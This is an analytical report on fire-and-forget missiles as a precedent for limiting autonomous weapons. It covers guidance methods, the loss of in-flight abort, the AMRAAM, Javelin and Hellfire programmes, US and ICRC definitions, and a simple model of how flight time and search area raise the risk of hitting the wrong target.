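# Fire-and-forget missiles as a precedent for limiting autonomous weapons

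## What does the user of a fire-and-forget weapon give up at launch?

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to the target after launch, with no input from the person who fired it. In most designs, nobody can call it back. Militaries have used homing weapons since the first homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and fire-and-forget missiles are now ordinary equipment for air forces, navies and armies.

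Since 2014, governments have discussed under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) what to do about weapons that pick their own targets. Fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, serve as a precedent in that debate, though what they are a precedent for is less clear. That depends on what the user gives up at launch, which in turn depends on how the missile finds its target.

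### How a missile reaches its target

The *Guest Editor's Introduction* to a journal issue on homing missiles (Palumbo, 2010) compares an unguided rocket to an arrow or a cannonball, which cannot change course once it is in the air. A guided missile can change course in flight, and guidance methods differ mainly in where the steering information comes from.

Under command guidance, all of the missile's guidance comes from outside it. *Guidance and Control*, a chapter of a US Navy weapons textbook, describes a version in which one or two radars track both the target and the missile, a computer calculates a collision course, and a transmitter sends corrections to a receiver in the missile. Short-range anti-tank weapons use a wire instead. The operator keeps an optical sight on the tank while a sensor tracks the missile's infrared signature, measures how far the missile has strayed from the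 line of sight, and sends corrections down the wire, which unspools in flight. *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* gives the American TOW anti-tank missile and Mk 48 torpedo as examples of wire-guided weapons.

Another method is semi-active homing, in which someone points a radar or laser at the target and the missile steers toward the reflection, which it detects with a receiver in its nose. The transmitter can sit on a ship or an aircraft, so it can be far more powerful than anything that fits inside a missile. *Missile Guidance* also counts laser-guided bombs such as the American Paveway series as semi-active, because the laser energy they follow comes from the launching aircraft, a second aircraft or a soldier on the ground. The beam has to stay on the target until impact. Where it is pointed also largely determines what gets hit, since the missile goes wherever the reflection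 is.

In the remaining method, the missile carries everything it needs. The sensor and software in its nose, together called the seeker, detect and follow the target. A passive seeker picks up what the target gives off, such as engine heat, propeller noise or radio signals. An active seeker transmits its own signal and detects the echo. Once an active missile has locked onto something, it needs no further human help, hence the name "fire-and-forget", which also applies to passive heat-seekers. Palumbo explains that limits on power and weight usually confine active homing to the last few seconds or tens of seconds before impact, so some other kind of guidance has to bring the missile close enough. A missile may therefore take updates from its launcher for most of the flight and guide itself only at the end.

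Much of what happens after launch depends on when the missile locks on. With lock-on before launch, the seeker is already following the target when the user fires. With lock-on after launch, the missile flies toward where the target should be, switches on its seeker there and homes on what it finds. An early example of lock-on after launch was the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then activated two underwater microphones that steered it toward the sound of a ship's propeller.

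Usage of the term "fire-and-forget" varies. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former US deputy secretary of defense, counts laser-guided weapons as fire-and-forget. The stricter usage is more helpful here because it excludes a weapon if a soldier has to hold a laser spot on the target until the bomb arrives.

### Abort came free with guidance

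Under command guidance and under illumination, the user could still change their mind after launch. With command guidance, an operator could divert the missile by swinging the sight away from the tank, because the electronics steer the missile toward the line of sight wherever it points. With illumination, a crew could switch off the radar, leaving the missile with no reflection to follow. That should make it miss, since *Guidance and Control* explains that a missile can lose sight of its target and miss when the target's shape scatters too little energy toward it.

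So a person could stop or divert these weapons between launch and impact. This ability, called in-flight abort, needed no equipment of its own because it was a by-product of the link engineers built to make the missile hit its target.

This is an inference from how the weapons work, not a record of crews calling off attacks. Aborting this way was also crude, because a diverted missile still lands somewhere. In the last moment of flight it will land close to the target whatever the operator does, and a well-aimed bomb that loses its laser spot late may not miss by much.

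Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note in a footnote to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that fire-and-forget has been normal for projectiles since the sling and stone, and that people have only recently been able to redirect them in flight. Whether the user of a fire-and-forget missile gives anything up therefore depends on the comparison. A TOW crew can steer its missile away from the target after launch, and the user of a fire-and-forget missile loses that option. People firing shells or dropping unguided bombs never had it, so compared with them the missile's user loses no ability to abort and gains a great deal of accuracy. By Work's figures, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the target, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less.

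The comparison with a sling stone is imperfect, though, because a homing missile changes course in response to what its seeker detects, and the seeker may detect the wrong thing. A stray shell hits whatever lies where it falls, but a homing missile can turn and follow a ship that nobody meant to attack. Compared with artillery users, then, missile users lost no ability to abort, but they took on a new kind of error that an abort could have helped correct.

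Being unable to abort also matters more on longer flights, because the user cannot act on anything learned after firing. In a flight of a few seconds, the user has hardly any time to learn anything. Some cruise missiles fly for hours, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that the people who launch them may have no current view of the target just before impact. Those people decide based on what the target is and a general estimate of the likely harm to civilians around it.

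### Choosing, guiding and stopping

Arguments about these weapons often fail to distinguish between choosing a target, guiding a weapon to it, and being able to stop the weapon on the way. Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless until one specifies the task, and they illustrate this with a long-range air battle. A computer shows the pilot a radar contact. The pilot cannot see the other aircraft and decides to attack based on its altitude, its speed, its reply (or lack of one) to an electronic identification signal, and the general situation. Once fired, the missile cannot be recalled and is in one sense autonomous, but the pilot chose which aircraft to attack.

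That choice of a particular target or group of targets, made when firing, is the launch-time decision. A fire-and-forget missile leaves it with the user. The missile takes over the guiding, and in most designs the ability to stop it goes as well. Other weapons divide the tasks differently:

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | Who or what steers after launch | Can a person stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
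| Shell, unguided bomb | User | Nobody | No |
| Wire- or radio-guided missile | User | User, or a computer at the launch site | Usually, by steering away |
| Missile following a radar or laser reflection | User | Seeker, following an outside beam | Usually, by cutting the beam |
| Fire-and-forget missile | User | Seeker | Usually not |
| Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile | User | Onboard navigation | Yes, by retargeting it over a datalink |
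| Patriot air defence in automatic mode | System, under pre-set rules | System | Crew can halt it, perhaps too late for the first shot |
| Harpy anti-radar drone | Weapon | Weapon | No |

The last three rows show that the tasks can be separated. Nobody steers a Block IV Tomahawk, but a person can give it a new target in flight over a datalink (a radio connection for sending it orders). A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects incoming missiles by itself while its crew watches and can shut it down. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The people who launch it do not know in advance which radar it will attack. Whether a person can abort an attack does not determine whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

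In two of these cases, the user picks the target only in a loose sense. A missile that locks on after launch may carry no data about the particular aircraft the pilot intends to hit. It searches for anything that fits its parameters inside the acquisition basket, the area its seeker covers when it switches on. The pilot is responsible for ensuring that the intended aircraft is the one in the basket. The other case is a weapon that carries smaller weapons, such as the American CBU-105 bomb, which Work describes. It flies to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. The user chooses the group but not the vehicle each munition hits.

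### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out, but two definitions are very common. One comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. This report calls it the US autonomy directive. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

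The other comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. In 2021 it described autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The wording in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is even closer to the American text.

The resemblance is a bit misleading, because the two bodies explain "select" differently. The Department of Defense considers a weapon only semi-autonomous if an operator picked out the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the users intend the weapon to attack nothing else. The ICRC looks instead at what triggers the strike. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalized "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature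 of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

The two tests classify some borderline weapons differently. The ICRC counts munitions like those in the CBU-105 as autonomous because each one fires at an object that matches a target profile. According to Work, the Pentagon considers them semi-autonomous because a human chose the group of targets. The ICRC also counts mines as crude autonomous weapons with a terrible record, while the US directive does not cover them.

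Both definitions of autonomous weapons exclude the ordinary fire-and-forget missile. The ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and the Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided their users follow certain procedures. Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because the pilot has a specific aircraft in mind but the seeker has only a target profile to match. The Department of Defense classifies them by the user's intentions and procedures, while the ICRC's wording leaves their status more open to dispute.

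In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used armed drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel called this "fire, forget and find", in a passage quoted by the weapons-law group Article 36. The manufacturer disputes that the Kargu-2 was acting autonomously. Still, the phrase correctly describes the step beyond fire-and-forget, which is to find the target after launch instead of before.

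### Permission, model or warning

What the missile is a precedent for can now be put more exactly, and there are three readings of it.

Fire-and-forget missiles might be a precedent for permitting autonomous weapons. Militaries accepted weapons that nobody could stop in flight, so on this view the lack of an abort is no objection to the next generation. This is close to the position of Work, who writes that American forces long ago handed their weapons a "proxy to select and engage targets" in the last stage of an attack, and who stresses that the US directive does not require a person to be able to intervene throughout. But in the cases he draws on, somebody had already chosen the target, or at least the group of targets. The precedent may not extend to weapons used without that choice.

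The missile might instead be a model for limits. On this reading, militaries accepted it only under conditions, which lawmakers could write into rules for newer weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the available controls into limits on the weapon itself (what it may attack, for how long and over what area), control of its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and arrangements for a person to supervise and step in. The paper is about autonomous weapons, not missiles, but the missile is a plausible model because limits on time, area and surroundings can work on a weapon that nobody can recall.

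The precedent might instead be a warning that militaries, having given up control over the missile in flight once that became useful, will give up more control for the same reason. The ICRC does not make this argument about missiles, but it describes a similar trend in autonomous weapons today. It reports that most of those in service attack only things like incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a human supervisor, and that militaries are loosening those constraints. The precedent could be both a model and a warning, since a military could have accepted the missile under real conditions and still drop those conditions later, once they became inconvenient.

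## Why did militaries stop guiding missiles all the way to the target?

The first American homing weapons did not reduce their users' control. From May 1943, aircraft dropped the Mk 24 torpedo, known as Fido, on German submarines. Like the German Wren, it steered toward the sound of its target. The aircrew could not have steered it themselves, because they could not see a submerged submarine and radio hardly penetrates seawater. They could not steer the older alternative, the depth charge, either.

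Militaries had more of a choice with the Bat glide bomb of 1945, because German aircrews had already sunk ships in 1943 with bombs that they steered by radio. The crewman with the joystick had to keep both the bomb and the ship in view until impact. The Bat, which Work describes as the first weapon of its kind in combat, carried its own radar and homed on the echo from a ship, so its crew could turn away after release.

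After the war, homing spread unevenly. The heat-seeking Sidewinder, first used in combat in 1958, needed nothing from the pilot after launch, but it had a short range. For longer shots, American fighters carried the radar-guided Sparrow, which needed the pilot's help all the way to the target. American infantry and helicopter crews were still guiding their anti-tank missiles to the target in the early 1990s. Deptula (2024), a retired American general, now counts thousands of missiles in air combat alone that need no such help, including Russian and Chinese types, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Three American programmes show how this change happened.

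### Sparrow and AMRAAM

The Sparrow, in service since 1956, used semi-active homing, so the fighter had to keep its radar on the target until the missile hit. A fighter's radar faces forward from the nose, so the pilot had to keep flying roughly toward an enemy who might be shooting back.

The aircraft can close on each other quickly while a pilot illuminates the target. Two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each close 6 kilometres in ten seconds. Pilots can see another aircraft at about three to four miles (5 to 6 kilometres), according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)* (1986). Ten seconds of illumination could therefore take a pilot from a comfortable distance into a dogfight.

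In the 1970s, the Air Force and Navy flew mock battles over Nevada between their newest fighters and small, cheap F-5s. The AIMVAL trials compared missile designs, and the companion ACEVAL trials tested how the number of aircraft on each side affected the outcome. The Congressional Budget Office reports that in AIMVAL, fighters that had to keep illuminating a target were especially vulnerable to enemy fire.

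The Sparrow had also done badly in combat. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, heat-seeking missiles, which were already fire-and-forget, destroyed about 200 Arab aircraft, while Sparrows destroyed about seven. Over Lebanon in 1982, heat-seekers destroyed about 50 aircraft and Sparrows two. The American services attributed the difference to short ranges and good weather rather than to fire-and-forget guidance. They expected neither condition in a war in central Europe, and they still wanted a radar missile because cloud and rain hide an aircraft's heat.

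In 1978 the US Air Force and Navy issued a joint requirement for a new missile, which became the AMRAAM. It was to carry its own radar, let a fighter attack several targets at once, and fit both services' aircraft. If the target is near enough, the pilot can turn away immediately after firing, which the services called "launch and leave". On a longer shot, the missile's own radar takes over only near the end. Until then, the pilot can either stay and send updates from the fighter's more powerful radar, or leave early and accept that the missile is flying on old information.

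Both missiles can reach targets tens of kilometres away, though the range depends heavily on altitude and the target's direction. If a missile averages one kilometre per second, a 30-kilometre shot takes half a minute, and a Sparrow pilot would have to illuminate the target the whole time.

In 1986 Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found that the AMRAAM programme had lowered the "F-pole" the services first required. F-pole is a measure of the distance between the launching aircraft and its target. Officials said they could not meet the original figure without harming other aspects of performance.

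Even so, the Air Force's chief of staff told Congress that an F-15 with AMRAAMs would destroy twice as many enemy aircraft as one with Sparrows. He claimed that an F-16, which could not carry Sparrows, would destroy six times as many with AMRAAMs as with Sidewinders. The details behind both estimates were secret.

### Dragon and Javelin

Infantry faced a similar problem. The gunner of a Dragon, a wire-guided anti-tank missile with a range of 1,000 metres, had to stay in position and keep the crosshairs on the tank until the missile hit.

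A gunner stays exposed after firing for as long as the missile is in flight. A Dragon missile averaged about 89 metres per second, so it took about 11.2 seconds to travel 1,000 metres and about half that to travel 500. A tank shell covers a kilometre in roughly a second, so at the longer range a tank crew that noticed the launch had about ten seconds to find the gunner and fire. Their shot could work without hitting anyone, because if the gunner flinched, the crosshairs moved and the missile followed them.

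GAO's *Antitank Weapons* (1987) cites an Institute for Defense Analyses estimate that, in a European war, direct fire would kill or wound 20 to 33 per cent of Dragon gunners for each shot they took. If the risk is the same for every shot, a gunner has a 20 to 41 per cent chance of getting through four shots. *Javelin* (Schaill, 1997), a US Army officer's study of the Dragon and the Javelin, estimates that a trained Dragon gunner could fire about four shots at most at tanks approaching from 1,000 metres.

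The Javelin, an infrared fire-and-forget missile that locks on before launch, began replacing the Dragon in the mid-1990s. According to GAO's *Javelin Antitank Weapon* (1992), gunners would not have to guide the missile after launch, so they could "rapidly fire a second missile or take cover".

When a gunner has to guide a missile all the way to the target, doubling the range doubles the gunner's exposure unless the missile also gets faster. A Javelin takes about 14.5 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, longer than a Dragon ever flew, but its gunner can spend all of that time behind a wall. The Javelin is also much faster than the Dragon over the Dragon's full range, which it covers in 4.6 seconds according to Marine Forces Reserve's *Marines at AOT increase survival rate with new firing system*. The other figures below are from Schaill.

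| | Dragon | Javelin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1,000 m | 2,500 m (officially 2,000 m) |
| Time to fly 1,000 m | 11.2 s | 4.6 s |
| Chance of destroying a stationary T-72 tank in tests | 40% | 91% |
| Gunners who survived mock battles | 66% defending, 79% attacking | 84–89% |
| Time between shots | About 40 s | About 40 s |
| Weight with one missile, for day and night use | 33 kg | 22 kg |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in survival came from fire-and-forget, since Javelin gunners could also fire from beyond the reach of a tank's machine guns and from small covered positions, and their launch was less conspicuous. The promised quick second shot is more doubtful, because in tests the Javelin and the Dragon both took about 40 seconds between firings. Schaill calculates that a Javelin gunner could fire 10 or 11 missiles at approaching tanks, compared with four for a Dragon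 gunner, but that is because the Javelin's longer range gives the gunner more than twice as long to shoot.

Accuracy is a better argument. The Army's missile command blamed three-quarters of Dragon misses on the jolt of the launch and on tracking errors in the last seconds of flight. A Javelin gunner doesn't track the target after launch, and in tests experienced gunners did no better than inexperienced ones. This mattered a good deal to an army that had little time to train people.

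### Laser and radar Hellfire

On helicopters the change was only partial. The original Hellfire, which armed the Apache attack helicopter from the 1980s, was laser-guided. If the Apache's own crew pointed the laser, the helicopter had to stay in sight of the tank until impact. At an average of 300 metres per second, a shot at 6 kilometres, within the missile's range of about 8, lasts 20 seconds, which is a long time to hover in view of anti-aircraft guns. If someone else pointed the laser, that person was in danger instead. Smoke, dust and fog could also block the beam.

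The radar-guided version, Longbow Hellfire, entered service in the late 1990s with about the same range and flight time. A radar in a dome above the Apache's rotor finds the targets, so the helicopter can hide behind trees or a ridge with little more than the dome showing. Each missile then homes in with its own small radar. The Army wanted its crews to spend less time in view, attack several vehicles in quick succession, and shoot through smoke and bad weather.

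The laser-guided Hellfire, however, stayed in service alongside the fire-and-forget version. Crews had good reason to want a fire-and-forget missile against massed tanks, but for many other targets they preferred to keep pointing a laser, because it let them pick out one particular vehicle or one window of a building. American drones later relied heavily on laser-guided Hellfires.

### Did the reasons require cutting the link?

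Protecting the crew was a reason in all three programmes, and it is the reason with the best evidence. But Dragon gunners were in danger because they had to stay in view of the tank, and a missile can stay linked to its gunner without requiring that. One of the three designs that competed to replace the Dragon had a camera in its nose and a fibre-optic cable that sent the picture to the gunner's screen. The gunner could lock the missile onto a target or steer it by hand until impact, and could do either lying down. The developers also considered a version that the gunner could operate at some distance from the launcher, which would have added perhaps 14 kilograms to the load. GAO expected the fibre-optic missile to protect gunners better than any version of the Dragon. The Army chose the infrared design that became the Javelin, although at least one of the alternatives would have given gunners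 both cover and control.

The ability to attack several targets at once is a stronger argument for not guiding missiles all the way to the target. A pilot who must illuminate one target can do little about the others, and NATO expected to be heavily outnumbered. Steering by hand would also have slowed the fibre-optic missile's gunners. In 1990, GAO's *Missile Procurement* found that the Air Force had not yet shown that a pilot could engage four targets simultaneously with AMRAAMs. By the 2010s, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was describing attacks on multiple targets as a standard capability of the missile.

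Protecting the crew and attacking multiple targets are both reasons to build a missile that needs no help from the pilot after launch, but neither requires taking away the pilot's ability to intervene, including to stop the missile.

Avoiding jamming might be that further reason, since an enemy cannot jam a link that does not exist. But the case for the AMRAAM was that its newer electronics would better resist the false signals that could deceive the Sparrow's guidance. This benefit did not depend on launch and leave, since the Navy planned to improve the Sparrow's resistance too. Seekers that work alone also have weaknesses. GAO warned that burning trees and vehicles could make an infrared-guided missile lose its lock, in which case a gunner connected to it by fibre-optic cable could take over.

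The wish to hit targets beyond visual range was even less of a reason to stop guiding missiles, because pilots could already fire Sparrows at aircraft they could not see. The AMRAAM extended this ability to the F-16, partly because it was lighter than the Sparrow. The F-16 also lacked the electronics to guide a Sparrow to its target, so the new missile saved some equipment on the aircraft. But in 1981 GAO estimated that modifying F-15s and F-16s to use the AMRAAM would cost up to $900 million.

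The remaining reason is that a datalink adds cost and weight. Work makes this argument about a later weapon, the LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly 70 miles and search for missile launchers on its own. A datalink would have let a person supervise it, but would have made it more expensive and given the enemy something new to attack. The Pentagon never fielded the LOCAAS because its leaders worried that, without that supervision, it would hit the wrong things.

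Weight was a serious concern for the infantry, but leaving out the cable did not solve the problem. A 1991 Department of Defense audit found the future Javelin too heavy for one person to carry a reasonable distance, and therefore unsuitable for the light infantry and airborne rangers who were supposed to use it.

### Doubts about cost and reliability

The new missiles cost far more than their supporters had promised. In 1977 the head of the AMRAAM programme told a Senate committee that the missile would cost half as much as a Sparrow. By 1986 the estimate was $396,000 each, against $221,000 for the latest Sparrow. Even without development costs, which the Air Force preferred to leave out, the AMRAAM was 60 per cent more expensive. The cost of the Javelin programme rose from $7.6 billion to $11.9 billion in about two years, partly because the Army stretched out production and partly because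 the contractor struggled to make the infrared sensor.

Neither missile worked reliably at first. GAO called the AMRAAM's reliability unacceptable in 1990, after many attempts to fix it. When soldiers tested early production Javelins in 1996, two missiles failed to leave the launch tube and another dived into the ground. The Army modified the design, carried out more test firings and reported that 81.5 per cent of missiles worked, just short of the required 82 per cent. But GAO (1996) found that before these later tests, officials had checked the missiles' production records and rejected about a third of the missiles. The Army replied that it had wanted to be sure of testing the latest design, and that it had since tested the rejected missiles or reviewed their records again. It admitted that the screening had made success more likely.

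By then, one of the original reasons had weakened. NATO had planned to face some 29,000 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe, but the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. The Army cut its planned purchase from 58,000 Javelins to 25,126. Senior Army officials told GAO that the missile was no longer meant for an urgent threat and would instead improve the Army's fighting ability in general. The loss of that threat did not lead anyone to return to guiding missiles by wire.

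### Doubts about hitting the wrong target

Misidentification is the doubt that bears most directly on losing the abort.

The AMRAAM could be fired at aircraft too far away for the pilot to see, which made it hard to tell friend from enemy. Fighters sent out a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment would answer. In 1981, GAO's *Progress and Problems of the Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile Program* warned that this system, which dated from the 1950s, was inadequate, and that the United States and its allies might therefore be unable to use the missile's full range. A replacement was coming, but nobody knew when. GAO recommended rules of engagement that would allow the best use of such missiles in the meantime.

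Five years later the argument was still going on. The Air Force said a combination of identification systems would solve the problem, and that in many cases pilots could fire beyond visual range even without them. The Congressional Budget Office noted that critics said the problem was still unsolved.

Under the Javelin's 1988 requirement, gunners had to be able to tell a tank from a truck, but not necessarily an American tank from an enemy one. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed more American Bradley fighting vehicles than the enemy did, and accounted for all nine M1A1 tanks that the Army permanently lost. Nevertheless, in 1992 the Army was considering a cheaper sensor with a less clear picture. GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense decide whether gunners needed to be able to identify their targets.

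The Army then tested this and found that gunners could distinguish friend from enemy to some extent, depending on the weather, the distance and their training. GAO reported that the Army was also developing identification equipment and expected to have it about five years after soldiers first received the missile.

All of these remedies apply before launch, so they make a mistaken launch less likely but don't help a gunner or pilot who notices the mistake a few seconds later.

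### Did anyone want to lose the abort?

None of the reasons above is an argument for making a missile impossible to stop. The people who compared these weapons do not seem to have treated losing the ability to stop one as a drawback, either. GAO's 1987 framework rated anti-tank weapons on their chance of hitting, chance of destroying the target, rate of fire, number of rounds available and the gunner's survival. Schaill used six criteria, including portability and ease of training. The Army compared two missiles as possible stopgaps until the Javelin arrived, and GAO's *Infantry Antitank Weapons Tests* (1992) lists the six measures it used, which include safety and resistance to countermeasures. None of these lists has a separate item for the ability to stop a missile in flight. The Congressional Budget Office list of the AMRAAM's improvements is detailed enough to include a less smoky motor,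 but it does not weigh what pilots would lose if they could not call the missile off. GAO's 1992 audit of the Javelin explains why the gunner would stop guiding the missile and discusses friendly fire at length, but it does not connect the two.

Losing the ability to abort therefore looks like a side effect that nobody examined. The evidence is not conclusive, since Congress had asked its auditors about cost and performance, and military planners may have discussed the matter elsewhere. Planners may also have thought of it and seen little to discuss, because a Javelin reaches a target at 1,000 metres in under five seconds, and a gunner who wanted the option to abort would have to keep watching the tank instead of taking cover, which was the point of the new missile.

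That explanation fits the Javelin better than the AMRAAM. Half a minute is long enough for a pilot to learn that a radar contact is friendly, and another aircraft or a ground radar may still be tracking the contact after the pilot has turned away. The AMRAAM could even receive updates in flight, though the Congressional Budget Office mentions them only as a way to hit targets at longer range.

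## What kept a missile that could not be recalled within bounds?

People who compared autonomous weapons to fire-and-forget missiles rarely discussed the inability to abort, but several conditions provided much of the protection that an abort would have. A person had chosen the target before firing. The flight was short, so the situation had little time to change. The seeker searched only a small area, which held few other objects it could mistake for the target. Militaries built many of these missiles for sea and air battles, where few civilians were likely to be nearby.

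### How the conditions worked together

Physical limits enforced some of the conditions. The American HARM missile homes on the signals of enemy radars. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons by a former Pentagon official, gives its speed as over 1,200 kilometres per hour and its range as just over 90 kilometres, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to circle, so an aircrew that fires one without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The Harpy drone, which also attacks radars, can search for two and a half hours. Scharre argues that this freedom to search, not the sophistication of its software, makes the Harpy autonomous.

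Other conditions depended on how people used the weapon. German submarines dived immediately after firing the Wren torpedo so that it would not home on them. The American Harpoon anti-ship missile can fly a zigzag course with its seeker off, passing ships that its user does not want to hit, and switch the seeker on only at a chosen point. American pilots call firing an AMRAAM that will lock on only after launch going "maddog", because the missile attacks the first target its seeker detects. The pilot has to make sure that this target will not be a friendly aircraft.

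A weapon could stay within bounds without meeting one condition if the others were strong enough. Nobody picks the individual vehicles that the CBU-105's 40 small munitions attack, but each munition searches for only a few seconds. Work puts the area they can cover at about 15 acres (0.06 square kilometres).

CAPTOR, an American naval mine introduced in 1979, is a more extreme case. It was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected an enemy submarine. Nobody chose which submarine it attacked, and a long time could pass before one came. Work nevertheless thinks the risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine was designed to detect a particular acoustic signature and not to respond to surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CAPTOR didn't need a person to choose its targets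 because almost anything that could trigger it was something its users wanted to sink.

### What the US autonomy directive requires

The Department of Defense turned some of this practice into policy in 2012, in the first version of the US autonomy directive. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets and time the shot by itself, as long as an operator selects the individual targets or the specific target group.

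A separate clause counts fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch weapons as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its acquisition basket are ones the operator selected. An AMRAAM that a pilot fires at one isolated aircraft easily meets this condition, but one fired into a crowded sky in the hope that it will find something hostile does not.

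The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". A reader could have taken the phrase to cover every T-72 tank in an enemy's army, so a weapon that hunted for them across a whole province might have passed as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense closed this gap in 2023 by requiring a specific target group to be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft". A weapon that could recognise a T-72 with perfect reliability would therefore be semi-autonomous only if a person chose which T-72s it attacked.

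This classification matters because the directive requires senior review for most autonomous weapons but not for purely semi-autonomous ones. Its general rules on time and area apply to both.

An obvious weakness of the clause is that it sets no minimum probability. Users have to do the best they can, but in a busy shipping lane that may not be very good. The directive allows some risk of an unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It calls for the chance of one to be at "acceptable levels", not as low as possible. The people who approve and use the weapon decide what level is acceptable.

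### How quickly the odds get worse

Flight time strongly affects what ends up in the basket. Suppose a missile flies to where the target was at launch and only then switches on its seeker. If the target moves at speed v and the flight takes time t, the target can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt around its old position. The circle's area is A = π(vt)², so doubling the flight time quadruples the area.

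The circle, of area A, may also contain other objects that the seeker cannot distinguish from the target. Suppose these are scattered at random, with an average of d per square kilometre. If we divide the circle into n small, equal patches, each has a chance of about dA/n of containing one, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − dA/n)ⁿ. As n increases, this approaches exp(−dA).

Take a tank moving at 10 metres per second and a missile that needs 15 seconds to reach it. The tank can travel 150 metres in that time, which gives a circle of about 0.07 square kilometres. If there is one similar vehicle per square kilometre, the chance that the circle contains no other is 93 per cent. (A Javelin does better than this over a similar flight time, because its seeker follows the tank throughout.)

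A ship moving at 15 metres per second can travel about 28 kilometres during a missile's 31-minute flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres. Even if there is only one similar ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the circle will contain two or three others on average, and the chance that it contains none is 8 per cent.

For a Harpoon, which can fly for roughly six minutes, the same assumptions about ships give a much better result:

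| | Tank, short flight | Ship, Harpoon | Ship, 31-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's speed | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Flight time | 15 s | 6 min | 31 min |
| Area the target could be in | 0.07 km² | 90 km² | 2,500 km² |
| Similar objects (assumed) | 1 per km² | 1 per 1,000 km² | 1 per 1,000 km² |
| Chance that no other is in the area | 93% | 91% | 8% |

These densities are illustrative, and real ships and vehicles bunch together in shipping lanes, convoys and columns. The calculation also assumes the missile searches the whole circle. A seeker that covered only a tenth of the 2,500 square kilometres would have a 78 per cent chance of finding no other ship. But if the target were equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the seeker would fail to find it nine times out of ten. Knowing the target's course helps with both problems, because the user can then aim at a smaller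 area that probably contains the target.

Even with other ships in the circle, the missile may find the intended one first. If it attacks the first ship it finds, and is equally likely to find any of them first, the chance of hitting the intended one is (1 − exp(−dA))/(dA). This is 37 per cent for the 31-minute flight and 97 per cent for the tank.

The other conditions fit into the same formula. A distinctive signature lowers d, because d counts only objects the seeker would confuse with the target. Empty surroundings also lower d. For the CAPTOR mine, d was close to zero, so it hardly mattered how large an area the mine covered or for how long.

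The LOCAAS, which the Pentagon never fielded, could by contrast search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. At one similar vehicle per square kilometre, that area would contain about 160 vehicles that the munition might mistake for a missile launcher. According to Work, the Pentagon worried more about it as the search got wider or longer, which the formula would predict.

The formula depends on a person having chosen the target, because the circle is centred on it. If nobody has chosen one, there is no intended ship to confuse with the others, so the user has to be willing to hit anything in the area that matches the target profile.

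### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The 31-minute flight is that of a real weapon, the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which the US Navy had in service from 1982 to 1994. The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* gives it a range of 460 kilometres and a speed of 880 kilometres per hour. Its radar guidance closely resembled the Harpoon's. Some distance from the target's expected position, the missile began flying a winding search pattern, scanning for the radar signals of enemy ships and using its own radar to lock on.

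Work explains that the pattern was meant to cover the area the target could have reached at top speed since launch, which is the circle calculated above.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that its users distrusted it and called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Its range exceeded that of the launching ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. Unless that aircraft kept watching, the crew became less certain of the target's position as the missile flew. The missile's search pattern partly made up for this, but the missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship, and a wider search was more likely to come across a merchant ship. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but crews were unlikely to get permission to fire in anything less.

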